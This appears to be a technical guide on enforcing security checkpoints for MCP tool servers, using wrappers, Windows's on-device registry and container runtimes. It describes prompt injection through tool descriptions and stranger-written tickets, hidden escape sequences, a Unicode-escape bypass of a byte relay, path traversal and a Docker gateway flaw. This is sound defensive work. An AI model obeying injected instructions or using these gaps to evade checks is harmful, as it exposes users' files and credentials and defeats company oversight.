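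None of these measures gives a remote files server access to Ana's laptop. The company could move her documents to shared storage that the gateway's machine can reach. The files server would then need separate permissions for each user, or Ben could read `budget.txt`. The server would still be unable to reach files that stay on the laptop.

Running the gateway and bridge on the laptop keeps the files server useful, and the local gateway could send its logs to the company. The company could instead run only the bridge on the laptop and connect it to a remote gateway through a tunnel. The contents of `budget.txt` would then travel to the gateway and back before reaching a host on the same laptop.

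## How does a launcher put a checkpoint on the stream?

A wrapper launcher is a program that the host starts in place of the real server. The wrapper then starts the real server and reads every message between the host and the server. For example, it can check a call to the files server on Ana's laptop without converting the call to HTTP.

### What changes in the server entry?

The security company Trail of Bits, in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), introduced an open-source wrapper called mcp-context-protector. Before Ana installs it, her entry for the files server names the server's own command:

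```json
"files": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
           "/Users/ana/Documents"]
}
```

Afterwards, the entry names the wrapper, and the old command becomes its arguments:

```json
"files": {
  "command": "/opt/mcp-context-protector/mcp-context-protector.sh",
  "args": ["--command-args", "/usr/local/bin/npx", "-y",
           "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
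           "/Users/ana/Documents"]
}
```

The host starts the wrapper and connects to its standard input and output. The wrapper creates a second pair of streams and starts `npx` with them. Each request from the client now goes to the wrapper, which checks it and writes it to the files server. Responses come back the same way.

The wrapper acts as an MCP server to the host and as an MCP client to the real server. It therefore works with any host that can start a stdio server, and neither the host nor the server needs a plugin. Each host starts its own copy of the wrapper, so Ben can't receive Ana's response, as he could with a badly written bridge. If the wrapper sends its own requests, such as an extra `tools/list`, it only has to avoid any `id` the client is using.

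Glama's *mcp-context-protector*, a copy of the tool's documentation, explains that Claude Desktop gives the programs it starts a very short list of folders to search for commands. The entry above therefore gives the full path to `npx`. The host gives the issue server's token to the wrapper, which has to pass it on, but MCP's official libraries don't do this by default.

One wrapper can also start several servers. Ecosyste.ms (2025), a catalogue of open-source projects, reproduces the documentation for MCP Gateway, a wrapper from the company Lasso Security. Ana's entry for it would be:

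```json
"mcp-gateway": {
  "command": "mcp-gateway",
  "args": ["--mcp-json-path", "~/.cursor/mcp.json", "--plugin", "basic"],
  "servers": {
    "files": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
               "/Users/ana/Documents"]
    }
  }
}
```

The host runs `mcp-gateway`, which opens the same configuration file and starts the servers listed under `servers`. Ana must also delete her original `files` entry. Otherwise the host starts a second files server directly, and the model can reach her documents without going through the filter.

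In the model's tool list, Lasso's wrapper replaces the files server's tools with `get_metadata`, which describes everything available, and `run_tool`, which runs whichever tool the model picks. This could weaken the host's own controls. If Ana's host remembers approvals by tool name, picking "always" for `run_tool` approves every tool on every server behind the wrapper.

### Hiding tools and checking calls

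If the company lets Ana's assistant read her documents but not change them, the wrapper removes `write_file` from the list of tools the files server returns before passing the list to the client. Hoop, which makes an MCP gateway, filters tool lists this way so that the model never attempts a call that the rules would block.

The client may keep using an old list, though. Since July 2026, every `tools/list` result has carried a `ttlMs` field, which sets how long the client may treat the list as fresh. The example from Model Context Protocol uses 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. With that setting, if an administrator bans a tool at 10:00, the model may still see it until 10:05. The wrapper can shorten this time or announce that the list has changed, but only subscribed clients receive the announcement.

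Hiding a tool also doesn't stop a client from calling it by name, so the wrapper has to check every `tools/call` message. For `read_file`, it compares the path with the permitted folder. Comparing the text isn't enough, because `/Users/ana/Documents/../.ssh/id_ed25519` starts with the permitted folder but leads to one of Ana's SSH keys. A shortcut inside Documents can also lead out of the folder. A wrapper on the laptop can look up where it leads, but a gateway on another machine can't.

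When a rule requires a person's approval, Hoop can hold that call while the rest of the session continues, because responses over stdio can arrive in any order. If the client cancels the call while it is held, the wrapper has to discard it, or a late approval could create a ticket that Ana no longer wants. Hoop can also limit the number of calls in a session, the rate of calls to each tool and the size of results.

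A server can also make requests during a call, so a malicious issue server might show Ana a form asking for her tracker password. By default, Hoop blocks both such forms and requests to use the host's language model. According to Model Context Protocol, both kinds of request now arrive inside a result marked `input_required`, so a filter that looks only for the older, separate requests would miss them.

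When the user fills in a form, the client repeats the tool call with the answers and a new `id`. The wrapper should check the answers as carefully as it checks arguments. It should also link the two calls in its log, or an investigator may think the server created two tickets instead of one.

### How should a wrapper refuse a call?

If the wrapper refuses a call, it writes nothing to the server and answers the client itself. The answer can be a JSON-RPC error with the call's original `id`:

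```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":9,"error":{"code":1001,"message":"Policy forbids write_file"}}
```

The code 1001 is arbitrary. Anthropic recommends choosing new codes outside the range from -32768 to -32000, which JSON-RPC reserves. A host can recognise this message as an error without interpreting any text, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the model never sees it. A failed tool result can give the model the reason:

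```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":9,"result":{"resultType":"complete","content":[{"type":"text","text":"Company policy allows reading in this folder, but not writing."}],"isError":true}}
```

When a call breaks a rule about arguments, a failed result is usually the better choice, because the model can then pick another folder or tell Ana about the rule. When a call names a tool that the wrapper has hidden, a JSON-RPC error is more suitable, and the wrapper can use the code -32602, as MCP servers already do for unknown tools. In both cases the wrapper should log the response as a policy refusal so that nobody mistakes it for a server fault.

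Notifications, such as a message that cancels a call, have no `id`, and MCP forbids any response to them. So if the wrapper blocks a notification, it can only drop the message and log the drop.

### What can the wrapper find in a result?

After the server runs a tool, the wrapper can still change or withhold the response. Lasso's `basic` plugin looks for ten kinds of secret, including GitHub tokens and AWS access tokens, and masks them. In the documentation's example, an agent asks for a file containing a token for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and receives the text with the token masked. Another plugin, `presidio`, masks personal details such as phone and credit card numbers.

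Masking depends on recognisable patterns. Ana's budget contains the line "Rent 1,200", which doesn't look like a token or a phone number, so both plugins would probably let it through. If the company wants to keep her finances from the model, it needs a rule on the file's path, which the wrapper has to apply before the server opens the file.

The Trail of Bits wrapper checks for prompt injection, which is text that tries to give the model instructions. It can pass each result to a detection program such as Meta's LlamaFirewall. If the program finds an attack, the wrapper quarantines the result and sends the host an error message. Ana can then review the result in a terminal. If she releases it, the model can fetch it with the `quarantine_release` tool.

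mcp-context-protector can also make hidden text visible. Terminals use special character sequences to set colours or move the cursor, and an attacker can use the same sequences to hide an instruction from Ana while the model still receives it. The wrapper replaces the invisible character that starts each sequence with the letters "ESC".

A filter has to check several places, because one result can hold the same data twice. A tool may return a JSON value in a field called `structuredContent` and repeat it as text for older clients, so a filter that masks only the text leaves the JSON copy intact. But if the server has published a schema for the JSON and the wrapper replaces a number in it with asterisks, a client that checks the schema may reject the whole result.

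A tool can also return a link to a file instead of the file's contents. The client fetches the contents with a separate request, `resources/read`, so the wrapper has to inspect those responses too.

The wrapper doesn't have access to Ana's conversation with the model, so even a thorough filter can't check whether she wanted the assistant to open `budget.txt`. Trail of Bits advises companies that need this kind of check to build it into the host.

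### Detecting a changed tool description

The model reads tool descriptions before it calls any tool, so checks on calls come too late to keep a malicious instruction in a description from reaching it. For example, the description of `create_issue` could include an instruction to paste a private file into every ticket.

mcp-context-protector deals with this by remembering what the user has approved. At first it blocks a new server completely and doesn't even show the model its tools. Ana reviews the server's descriptions and general instructions in a terminal, and the wrapper saves the approved version. If a tool's description or arguments later change, the wrapper withholds that tool until she approves the new version. A change to the server's general instructions blocks the whole server.

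According to Glama's copy of the documentation, the wrapper compares versions when it connects and again when the server announces a change. But a malicious server could change a description without announcing it, so a safer wrapper would also compare every tool list it passes on.

The comparison covers instructions, descriptions and argument schemas, but not a tool's read-only and destructive marks. A host might skip its approval prompt for read-only tools, so a wrapper should also check these marks for changes.

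The approval doesn't cover the server's code. Ana's entry runs `npx` without a version number, so `npx` may fetch a new release under the same command. If the new release has the same descriptions but secretly copies every file it reads, the wrapper won't detect the change. Because the wrapper identifies a server by its exact command, Ana also has to approve the same server again if she adds a second folder to the arguments.

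Frequent updates could make the approvals useless. Trail of Bits warns that users may stop reading the changes carefully or turn the wrapper off. It suggests that companies with many changing servers have security engineers review updates centrally. That seems better for most employers, since Ana has little reason to know what a suspicious tool description looks like.

Another team has proposed the Extended Tool Definition Interface, in which developers would sign their tool definitions so that a host could verify who had changed a description. This would spare users some of the reviews, but developers of both hosts and servers would have to adopt it, while a wrapper works with existing software.

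### Why does the wrapper have to parse the messages?

A simpler program could copy bytes between the host and the server without interpreting them. It could record all the traffic and search it for patterns such as credit card numbers. Hoop sells a relay of this kind for HTTP alongside its full gateway. The main weakness, as Hoop's documentation explains, is that the relay can't distinguish a call to `delete_issue` from a tool result that contains the text "delete_issue".

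Suppose the company tells a byte relay on Ana's laptop to block anything that contains `delete_project`. If Ana asks her assistant to read a manual that mentions the tool, the relay blocks the manual. It also misses real calls, because JSON allows several spellings of the same text:

```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":10,"method":"tools/call","params":{"name":"delete\u005fproject","arguments":{"project":"website"}}}
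```

In JSON, `\u005f` is another way to write an underscore. The issue server reads the name as `delete_project` and deletes the project.

A byte relay also cannot refuse a call properly, because it would have to read the call's `id` to write a response that the client could match to its request. Without the `id`, it can only drop the line, which leaves the client waiting, or close the stream, which ends every other call too. Hiding a tool requires parsing, because the relay would have to find where the tool's definition starts and ends.

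The wrapper and the server may parse the same message differently. For example, if a message contains two `name` fields, the wrapper might use the first and the server the second. The wrapper can reject such messages, or send a new message built from the values it checked instead of forwarding the original bytes.

### How current are these tools?

MCP has changed since both wrappers appeared. Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners* (2026), updated in November, lists version 1.2.0 from 21 January as the last release of Lasso's gateway. PyPI's *recent updates for mcp-gateway* (2026) shows a version 1.2.1 one day later. Both releases came out six months before the July 2026 version of MCP. The gateway may still work with hosts that can fall back to the older protocol, but a company should test this with each host it uses.

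mcp-context-protector was in beta in July 2025. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol*, a page of security resources, still offers it and tells users to install it from the source code. It needs the same compatibility test. A company that adopts either wrapper should also be ready to maintain it, because a wrapper that can't handle a new host's messages will tempt users to restore the old server entry.

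### Where do the rules and logs live?

A wrapper on the laptop can use rules that the company sets centrally, but the check itself has to happen somewhere, and so does the logging. The existing tools divide the work differently:

| Tool | Where the files server runs | Where the check happens | Where approvals or logs go |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-context-protector | Ana's laptop | Ana's laptop | Files in her home folder |
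| Lasso, with its `lasso` plugin | Ana's laptop | Lasso's web service | Local log files or a local database, with a separate plugin |
| Hoop, in `client-stdio` mode | Ana's laptop | A Hoop program on another machine | Hoop's session records |

With mcp-context-protector, nothing has to leave the laptop. But it stores its approvals in an ordinary file that any program running under Ana's account can normally edit, including the server that the wrapper is supposed to check. A malicious server could add its own new descriptions to the approved list.

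The other two keep the decision out of reach of programs on the laptop, but they send private data elsewhere. Lasso's plugin sends requests and responses to Lasso's web service, so an outside company would receive the contents of `budget.txt`. With Hoop, the server process runs beside Ana's files while a Hoop program elsewhere inspects the messages, so the file's contents travel over the network and back.

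A company could instead write its rules centrally and send a copy to each laptop. The wrapper would verify the company's signature on the rules, apply them locally and upload its log. The log needn't contain whole documents. Hoop records the tool's name, how long the call took, which rule blocked it and a hash of its arguments. An investigator can use the hash to test whether a call used a particular path, although the log doesn't contain the path.

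A wrapper that consults a central service also needs a rule for when the service doesn't respond. If it lets calls through, anyone who can block the connection can bypass the company's policy, but if it refuses them, a fault in the service stops everyone's tools from working. Lasso's documentation doesn't specify which of these its plugin does, so a buyer should test it by disconnecting the service.

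Local copies of the rules make an outage less serious. The wrapper could keep applying the last rules it received until they expire, perhaps after a day. Until then, it could let Ana's assistant read her documents but refuse any call that needs a fresh approval. Once the rules expire, it should refuse every call. It should also store log entries until it can upload them.

The choice matters less when Ana loses her internet connection. A model in the cloud can't request tool calls then, and the issue server can't contact the tracker. The choice is harder when only the policy service fails, or when the model runs on the laptop.

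### Which servers does a wrapper miss?

A wrapper checks only the servers whose entries name it. Each host keeps its own list of servers, and Majeed and colleagues found no standard name for the file that holds it. For example, NextChat uses `mcp_config.json`, and ChatMCP's desktop version uses `mcp_server.json`.

mcp-context-protector can find and rewrite the configuration files of six hosts: Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Continue.dev, Cursor, Visual Studio Code and Windsurf. It doesn't automatically find configuration files inside project folders. If Ana downloads a colleague's project that has its own list of servers, her code editor may start them without the wrapper. She can wrap that file too, but she has to know that it exists and give the tool its name.

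An administrator can't just rewrite every entry once, because Ana may add a server the next day. The company would need to search for new entries regularly, and scanners can help. According to Agent Security Index, Snyk Agent Scan looks for agents and MCP servers on a machine, but a scan can only report an unwrapped server that is already there.

mbgsec's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), a blog response to Trail of Bits, doubts that developers will accept the extra step. They would have to set up servers through the wrapper instead of the app stores built into Claude, ChatGPT or Cursor. mbgsec also argues that chaining several gateways isn't practical, so developers will pick one that offers logging and caching along with security.

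The first objection is strong, because every server that a store installs needs another change to its entry. The second is slightly overstated, because each wrapper behaves like an ordinary MCP server, so one can start another. But the combination may check less than it seems to. If mcp-context-protector starts Lasso's gateway, it saves the approved descriptions of `get_metadata` and `run_tool`. The files server's descriptions arrive later, as the result of a `get_metadata` call. mcp-context-protector can scan that result for attacks, but doesn't compare the descriptions with an approved version.

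### Can the operating system be the launcher?

An operating system could keep one list of servers for all hosts to share and put its own checkpoint in each entry. Microsoft is building this for Windows. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced an on-device registry (ODR) where developers can register MCP servers for agents to find. Windows includes some servers of its own, such as one for File Explorer.

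The security company Origin examined a preview version by reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates without its source code. As Origin's *ODR* (2026) explains, Windows rewrites a server's entry when the server is registered. The new entry starts a Microsoft program, `odr.exe`, in place of the server:

```json
"mcp_config": {
  "command": "odr.exe",
  "args": ["mcp", "--proxy", "package-name-of-the-files-server"]
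}
```

If Ana had a Windows laptop and a packaged version of the files server, a connection would work roughly like this:

1. Her host runs `odr.exe`, as it would run any stdio server.
2. `odr.exe` identifies the host from its process, its signing certificate and its package details. It doesn't accept certain programs as clients, including Command Prompt and PowerShell.
3. It checks the policies for the server.
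4. It checks whether Ana has allowed this host to use this server. If she hasn't, Windows asks her.
5. It starts the server under a separate user account and relays the messages.

The second step gives Windows an advantage over the other wrappers. A stdio message contains only the client's unverified claim about its own name, but the operating system can inspect the program that made the connection. Windows also protects Ana's answers better than mcp-context-protector does. Origin found them in a database that only the system account could open, so a server running under an ordinary account can't approve itself. (On machines without a certain feature switched on, Windows keeps them in its settings registry instead.)

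Because the server runs under a separate account, it can't open Ana's files until she gives permission, even if its code is malicious. In the version that Origin examined, the only file permission in the database was for "known folders", Windows's term for standard locations such as Documents. Ana could therefore share her documents with the files server without sharing her SSH keys, but she might not be able to share a single file.

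The consent Origin documented covers a host's use of a whole server. If Ana picks "always allow" for the issue server, Windows doesn't ask again, whether the model calls `create_issue` or `delete_project`. A company that wants to allow one tool and block the other would still need a filter that checks tool names.

Windows also records an event when Ana answers a consent prompt, including the host, the server and her decision. Origin counted about two dozen other kinds of event, some of which occur when a client calls a tool. An employer that needs the arguments of each call would need to check whether those events include them. Microsoft says administrators can control each agent's access to servers through Intune, its tool for managing company computers.

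Requests from the system account skip parts of these checks. An administrator can also turn on a bypass mode for servers that don't use Microsoft's MSIX package format. That mode was off on Origin's test machine.

The registry's release status was still uncertain in late 2026. It first reached testers in a preview build, according to Winaero's *Windows 11 Build 26220.7344 (Dev/Beta) Introduces Model Context Protocol*. In March 2026, Origin still had to turn on the "Experimental agentic features" setting to use it, and Microsoft's documentation carries a warning about prerelease software. In October, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft had released MXC, its execution containers for agents, for general use. MXC is a different feature, so its release doesn't show that the registry is ready. It is safer for companies to treat the registry as a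 preview until Microsoft announces otherwise.

`odr.exe` doesn't receive calls to servers started outside the registry. Developers don't have to register their servers, and according to Microsoft's documentation, as quoted by Origin, directly installed MCP bundles are excluded from both the registry and the contained environment. If a host on a Windows laptop starts the files server with `npx` from its own configuration file, the server runs under the user's account and its calls don't go through `odr.exe`.

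## What does running the server in a container add?

A container limits which files a tool server can reach and which network connections it can make. It doesn't add a checkpoint for tool calls, because a host can start a container directly and exchange messages with it over stdio, as with any other child process. To check the calls, a company needs a container runtime for MCP, which starts the container and controls its input and output streams.

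### Containment without a checkpoint

The operating system gives the programs in a container their own files, their own network connection and their own list of running processes. A container starts from an image, a package that holds a program and the other software it needs. If the issue server runs in a container, it can't open Ana's SSH keys, because the keys aren't in the container's file system.

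In Docker's *Securing Model Context Protocol* (2025), a developer moves a server into a container just by changing its server entry. For the issue server, the new entry could be:

```json
"issues": {
  "command": "docker",
  "args": ["run", "-i", "--rm", "-e", "TRACKER_TOKEN",
           "example/issue-server:latest"],
  "env": {"TRACKER_TOKEN": "secret-value"}
}
```

The `-i` option keeps the container's standard input open, and `-e` copies the token into the container. Ana's client writes each call to the `docker` command, which passes it to the issue server. No network gateway receives the call, and nothing between the client and the server checks the tool's name. Docker calls this setup "only half the story", partly because whoever writes the entry still chooses the container's options, and one more option could give the server access to Ana's whole home folder.

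Docker Sandboxes, a separate product, isolates the agent instead of its tools. According to Docker's *MCP gateway*, local stdio servers run outside the sandbox, directly on the user's machine, but the agent can reach them only through a gateway. A company can then check the agent's calls, but a malicious server can still access Ana's files.

| Arrangement | What limits the server? | Does a checkpoint outside the host receive the call? |
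|---|---|---|
| Host starts the server with `npx` | Only the permissions of Ana's account | No |
| Host starts a container directly | The container's options | No |
| Docker Sandboxes with a local stdio server | Only the permissions of Ana's account, unless the command starts a container | Yes |
| Runtime starts the container and controls its streams | The runtime's settings | Yes |

An inventory therefore can't count every entry that runs `docker` as governed. *Codex CLI and Docker MCP Toolkit* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an entry that runs `docker mcp gateway run`, which starts Docker's own gateway. Another of Docker's sample entries starts a container holding only a small relay program that connects the host to a gateway already running. That entry looks almost the same as the one above, and only the arguments show which leads to a checkpoint.

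### One call through a runtime

ToolHive, an open-source runtime from Stacklok, puts a checkpoint on the tool call and another on the server's outbound traffic. Suppose Ana's company uses it to run the issue server with this permission profile:

```json
{
  "network": {
    "outbound": {
      "insecure_allow_all": false,
      "allow_host": ["tracker.example.com"],
      "allow_port": [443]
    }
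  }
}
```

Ana's server entry now holds a web address that belongs to ToolHive. When her assistant opens a ticket, the call travels as follows:

1. Her client sends the `create_issue` call as an HTTP POST to ToolHive's proxy. The proxy may run on her laptop or, if the company uses ToolHive's version for Kubernetes, at a central address.
2. If the company has set up logins and policies, the proxy checks who is calling and which tool the call names. A refused call goes no further.
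3. The proxy writes the call to the container's standard input as one line, as a bridge does.
4. The issue server prepares its request to the tracker. Its HTTP library reads the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable and connects to a second container, the egress proxy, which filters outbound traffic.
5. The egress proxy finds the tracker's name and port in the profile and opens the connection.
6. The tracker's response comes back through the egress proxy. The server writes its result to standard output, and ToolHive returns it to Ana's client.

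If the server also tried to send a copy of the ticket to an unknown address, the egress proxy would refuse the connection.

On an ordinary laptop, a program can ignore `HTTPS_PROXY` and connect directly. Stacklok's *Network isolation* explains that ToolHive prevents this by connecting the server's container only to an internal network with no route to the outside, so connections that don't use the egress proxy fail. Some legitimate servers also break because their HTTP libraries don't read `HTTPS_PROXY`.

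Each isolated server also has its own egress proxy, which keeps a separate log. Unlike a company firewall's records, this log links the connection to the issue server, but still not to a particular tool call.

### Files, secrets and destinations

A mount makes a folder on the laptop appear inside a container. According to Stacklok's *File system access*, servers in ToolHive can't reach the laptop's files until somebody grants access. Ana could start the files server with a command adapted from Stacklok's *Filesystem MCP server guide*:

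```
thv run --permission-profile none \
  --volume /Users/ana/Documents:/projects:ro \
  filesystem -- /projects
```

Her Documents folder appears in the container as `/projects`. The `ro` makes it read-only, and the `none` profile blocks outbound connections.

A mount is harder to get around than a wrapper's check on the path. Ana never mounted her SSH keys, so `/projects/../.ssh/id_ed25519` doesn't exist in the container, and a shortcut in Documents that points to the keys doesn't work. With a read-only mount, `write_file` fails even if the server's code is malicious. But paths are different inside the container. The assistant has to ask for `/projects/budget.txt`, so the company must write its rules for that path and keep a record of the mounts to interpret its logs.

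ToolHive can also hide files inside a mounted folder if Ana lists them in a file called `.thvignore`. Stacklok warns that the patterns match only items at the top of the mounted folder, so `.ssh/` would hide `/projects/.ssh` but not `/projects/old-laptop/.ssh`. Mounting a smaller folder is safer.

A runtime can keep the tracker's token out of the host's configuration file. ToolHive copies a stored secret into the environment variable the server expects. Docker's gateway gets secrets from Docker Desktop by default. In GitHub's gateway specification, the configuration holds a placeholder such as `${TRACKER_TOKEN}`, and the gateway fills it in from its own environment. If the variable is missing, the gateway must refuse to start.

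The server still needs the token, so a malicious issue server could misuse it. The list of permitted destinations would stop the server from sending the token directly to an attacker, but not from writing it into a ticket that the attacker can read. The runtime's store of secrets also becomes a target. Zero Day Initiative (2026), a programme that publishes software flaws, reported that Docker Desktop stored secrets for MCP servers in plain text, where an attacker already running code on the machine could read them. Docker responded that this affected only a beta version.

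The list of destinations protects Ana only if somebody writes one. ToolHive uses the profile the user supplies or, if there isn't one, the server's default profile in ToolHive's registry. The default for GitHub's server, for example, permits GitHub's domains on port 443. If a server has neither, ToolHive lets it contact any website. Ana's `example-issue-server` would have neither, so a company should write a profile for every server outside the registry.

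Even a strict profile lists only names and ports, so like a firewall rule it can't allow `create_issue` and block `delete_project`.

The egress proxy handles only HTTP and HTTPS, so to run an MCP server that connects directly to a database, the user has to turn off ToolHive's network isolation for that server, which removes the whole list of destinations. A user can also turn off isolation by accident by letting the container share the laptop's own network, in which case ToolHive logs a warning. If an administrator explicitly sets `--isolate-network=true`, ToolHive stops with an error instead.

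A server in a container might also try to connect to the laptop itself, which may run databases or other services that trust any local program. ToolHive blocks these connections by default, even under the profile that permits every website. The option that lifts this block opens all the laptop's ports, including those the profile doesn't list.

### How do three designs compare?

Docker's MCP Gateway, ToolHive and GitHub's specification all start a server in a container and control its streams, but they have different defaults.

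| | Docker's MCP Gateway | ToolHive | GitHub's specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the container? | The gateway, when the host needs one of the server's tools | ToolHive, when someone runs or installs the server | The gateway, on the first request |
| Which transport does the client use? | stdio by default, or HTTP | HTTP | HTTP |
| What does it log? | Tool calls, by default | Outbound web connections, plus an audit log of calls if the company sets one up | Errors, plus a trace of each tool call if the company sets one up |
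| What does it deny by default? | Messages that seem to contain secrets | Access to the laptop's files and services, and destinations outside the server's profile | stdio servers without a container, requests without the API key, and traffic between containers |
| What does it leave open by default? | Outbound connections, and images without a verified signature | Every website, for a server with no profile | All of a server's tools |

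According to Docker's *MCP Gateway*, when an application needs a tool, the gateway finds the right server, starts its container if necessary, adds credentials and restrictions, and forwards the request. By default the host starts the gateway as a child process and communicates with it over stdio, so the gateway works like a wrapper launcher. It can check every call it receives, but those calls still don't reach a gateway elsewhere on the network.

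The same page describes the containers as having restricted network access, but Docker's list of gateway options shows `--block-network` and `--verify-signatures` both off by default. A log line reproduced by the community site Collabnix shows a server starting on Docker's ordinary bridge network, which normally allows connections to the internet. Each server is, however, limited to one processor and 2 GB of memory.

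An administrator can switch the gateway from its default stdio mode to HTTP, which lets other programs connect to it. Docker's *Highlights from AWS re:Invent* shows this setup for the coding agent Kiro, whose server entry then holds the gateway's address. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports that a malicious web page could use the servers behind the gateway when versions up to 0.27.0 ran over HTTP. Version 0.28.0 fixed this flaw, which did not affect stdio mode.

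Docker documents much finer rules for the gateway in Docker Sandboxes. According to Docker's *MCP access policies*, if a user's organisation has turned enforcement on, the gateway denies every call that no rule permits. Otherwise, it permits everything. An administrator can also forbid developers to register local stdio servers, including servers in containers that run on the user's own machine.

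These rules can test a call's arguments. In an example from Docker's *MCP policy reference*, an agent may approve an expense of up to 500. Permitting only expenses up to 500 is safer than forbidding those above 500, because the gateway leaves out arguments it can't interpret. If a call has no readable amount, the rule that forbids larger expenses doesn't match, and a broader rule may let the call through. With the rule that permits smaller expenses, the gateway blocks the call unless another rule permits it.

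A rule can also require approval, but the gateway sends the approval prompt to the client that made the call. The prompt leaves out the call's arguments, so Ana could approve a new ticket without seeing its text. An autonomous client can answer the prompt itself. Docker recommends banning outright any action that must never happen.

ToolHive's strength is isolation, and it has turned network isolation on by default since version 0.30.1. Checks on individual calls take more work, because a company has to connect ToolHive to its login system and logging tools. In *ToolHive*, a review for Help Net Security, Pogorelec (2026) concluded that installing the software on a laptop provides isolation but that governance is "a second project."

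GitHub designed its specification for automated workflows, where nobody is present to answer prompts. The gateway reads a list of servers, then prints a new configuration in which every entry is a web address with a key. The agent uses this configuration, so it never needs the commands that start the servers.

GitHub's gateway can send a trace of each call to a monitoring system. The trace must include the server, method, tool and HTTP status. It doesn't have to include the arguments, so it would show that an agent called `read_file` but may not show which file it read. The gateway must keep handling calls when the monitoring system is unavailable, so an outage can leave gaps in the record.

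The specification has settings for each server's mounts, environment variables and tools, but none for the network destinations it may reach, so a company would need another control for outbound traffic. The list of permitted tools is also worth testing, because the gateway passes it to the agent's configuration. If only the agent enforces the list, the gateway may still accept calls to tools that aren't on it.

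One of GitHub's sample configurations runs the files server in a general-purpose JavaScript image and uses `npx` to fetch the server when the container starts. The developer doesn't have to build an image, but pinning the image's version doesn't pin the server's code. The sample also has no mounts, so the server couldn't read a user's documents without further changes.

### The flaw in Docker's gateway

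A runtime that sets a container's limits can also remove them. In June 2026, Docker disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-55887, in versions 0.21.0 to 0.42.1 of its gateway. CERT-Renater's *Argument injection via OCI image label YAML in Docker MCP Gateway* (2026) reproduces Docker's advisory in full.

An image's author can attach labels to it, which are short pieces of text that describe its contents. Docker's gateway read from one of these labels both a server's description and settings for starting the container, including the folders to mount and the user account to run under. The gateway passed these settings on without checking where they came from.

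Whoever built a malicious image could therefore choose the image's permissions, including access to the machine's entire disk. This was enough to run code on the machine as root, the account with full control. The attack worked only if the victim used the malicious image or a catalogue that drew on it. Docker rated the severity 8.7 out of 10.

The malicious container had extra privileges from the start, so the attacker didn't have to break out of a properly restricted one. For the same reason, it didn't help that Docker's gateway starts containers with a setting that stops programs from gaining new privileges. Ana would have been safer in one respect running the same program with `npx`, because it would have had only her account's permissions.

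Version 0.42.2 fixes the flaw by reading only descriptive information from the label. Anyone with an older version should upgrade. The researcher Jabr Al-Otaibi found the flaw, and Docker received the report on 20 May, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026).

A launcher shouldn't take a program's permissions from the program's author. Mounts, user accounts and destinations should come from settings the company controls. Verifying an image's signature isn't a substitute, because it confirms who published the image, not whether its settings are safe.

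The launcher also needs protection. In Collabnix's guide, the gateway runs in a container that can send commands to Docker. A program with that access can start another container with any folder mounted, so a company should guard the gateway as carefully as an administrator's account.

### What can a contained server still do?

The files server needs access to Ana's files to be useful. Once she mounts Documents, a malicious version of the server can read everything in the folder, and can change or delete it if she also allows writing. The container still protects her SSH keys and, with the `none` profile, stops the server from sending her documents out itself. But each result goes back to the host, which may pass it to a model in the cloud.

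Permitted calls can also combine to do harm. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to summarise a ticket that a stranger wrote. The ticket contains hidden instructions to read `budget.txt` and paste its contents into a reply:

| Step | Does it break a container's rules? |
|---|---|
| The issue server fetches the stranger's ticket | No, the tracker is a permitted destination |
| The files server reads `budget.txt` | No, the file is in a mounted folder |
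| The issue server posts the budget as a reply | No, the tracker is a permitted destination |

GitHub's specification forbids containers to communicate with each other, but that wouldn't help here, because the files server never contacts the issue server. Instead, the model passes the text from one to the other. An instalment of Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) describes an actual theft of data through prompt injection on GitHub.

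GitHub's draft includes a partial defence, called a guard policy, that applies only to GitHub's own MCP server. Before the gateway returns an issue or other item to the agent, it gives the item a trust level based largely on the author's relationship to the project. In public projects, the default threshold removes items from people who aren't owners, members or collaborators, unless the project's settings list those people as trusted. A maintainer can review a stranger's issue and add a label that lets it through.

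If Ana's tracker were GitHub, the guard policy would have kept the stranger's ticket from the model. It wouldn't block an instruction a trusted colleague had accidentally copied into a ticket. For a different tracker, the company would have to build a similar filter from whatever that tracker records about ticket authors.

Some servers can't do their job from inside a container. A server that controls a design program on Ana's Mac has to reach her screen and open applications, which an ordinary Linux container can't do. A browser can run in a container, but it won't be the one where Ana is logged in to her accounts. Servers that operate browsers or whole computers drove the rise in action tools that Stein measured, so some of the most powerful local servers may be among the hardest to run in a container.

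Containers also require more than `npx` does, since the laptop needs container software and enough memory for every server. MCPProxy (2026), a project that offers container isolation as an option, calls it "heavyweight" and reports that most developers run their servers directly on their machines, though it gives no count. A company can still check the calls to a server run this way by using a wrapper or an arrangement like Docker Sandboxes, but the server's code will have whatever access Ana's account gives it.

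## When is the checkpoint unavoidable?

A checkpoint is unavoidable only if nobody can reach the files or the tracker without passing through it. Bridges, wrapper launchers, Windows's `odr.exe` and container runtimes each provide a way to reach a tool server through a checkpoint. None of them alone prevents a bypass, because anyone who can start a program on a laptop can also start a tool server directly. Companies can make this harder with managed client settings and network lockdown. How much a bypass matters depends on the server. The issue server can do little without a token, while the files server needs only Ana's own permissions.

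### How do the mechanisms compare with a reference monitor?

The table applies Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor to each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Does every access go through it? | Does it resist tampering? | Is it small enough to test completely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge on a company machine | No. It receives only the calls that clients send to its address. | Mostly. Programs on Ana's laptop can't change it, but anyone who can edit its configuration can run a program on its machine. | Unlikely. It has to renumber requests, translate cancellations and support several versions of MCP. |
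| Wrapper launcher | No. It checks only the servers whose entries name it. | Not if it runs under Ana's account, where her other programs can normally edit its files. | Possibly, if it checks only tool names and paths. Filters for secrets or prompt injection are much harder to test. |
| Operating-system proxy (`odr.exe`) | No. It receives only calls to servers that start through the on-device registry. | Mostly. Windows protects the user's consent decisions, but an administrator can turn on a bypass mode. | No. It relies on many other parts of Windows, and Origin had to reverse engineer it to learn how it works. |
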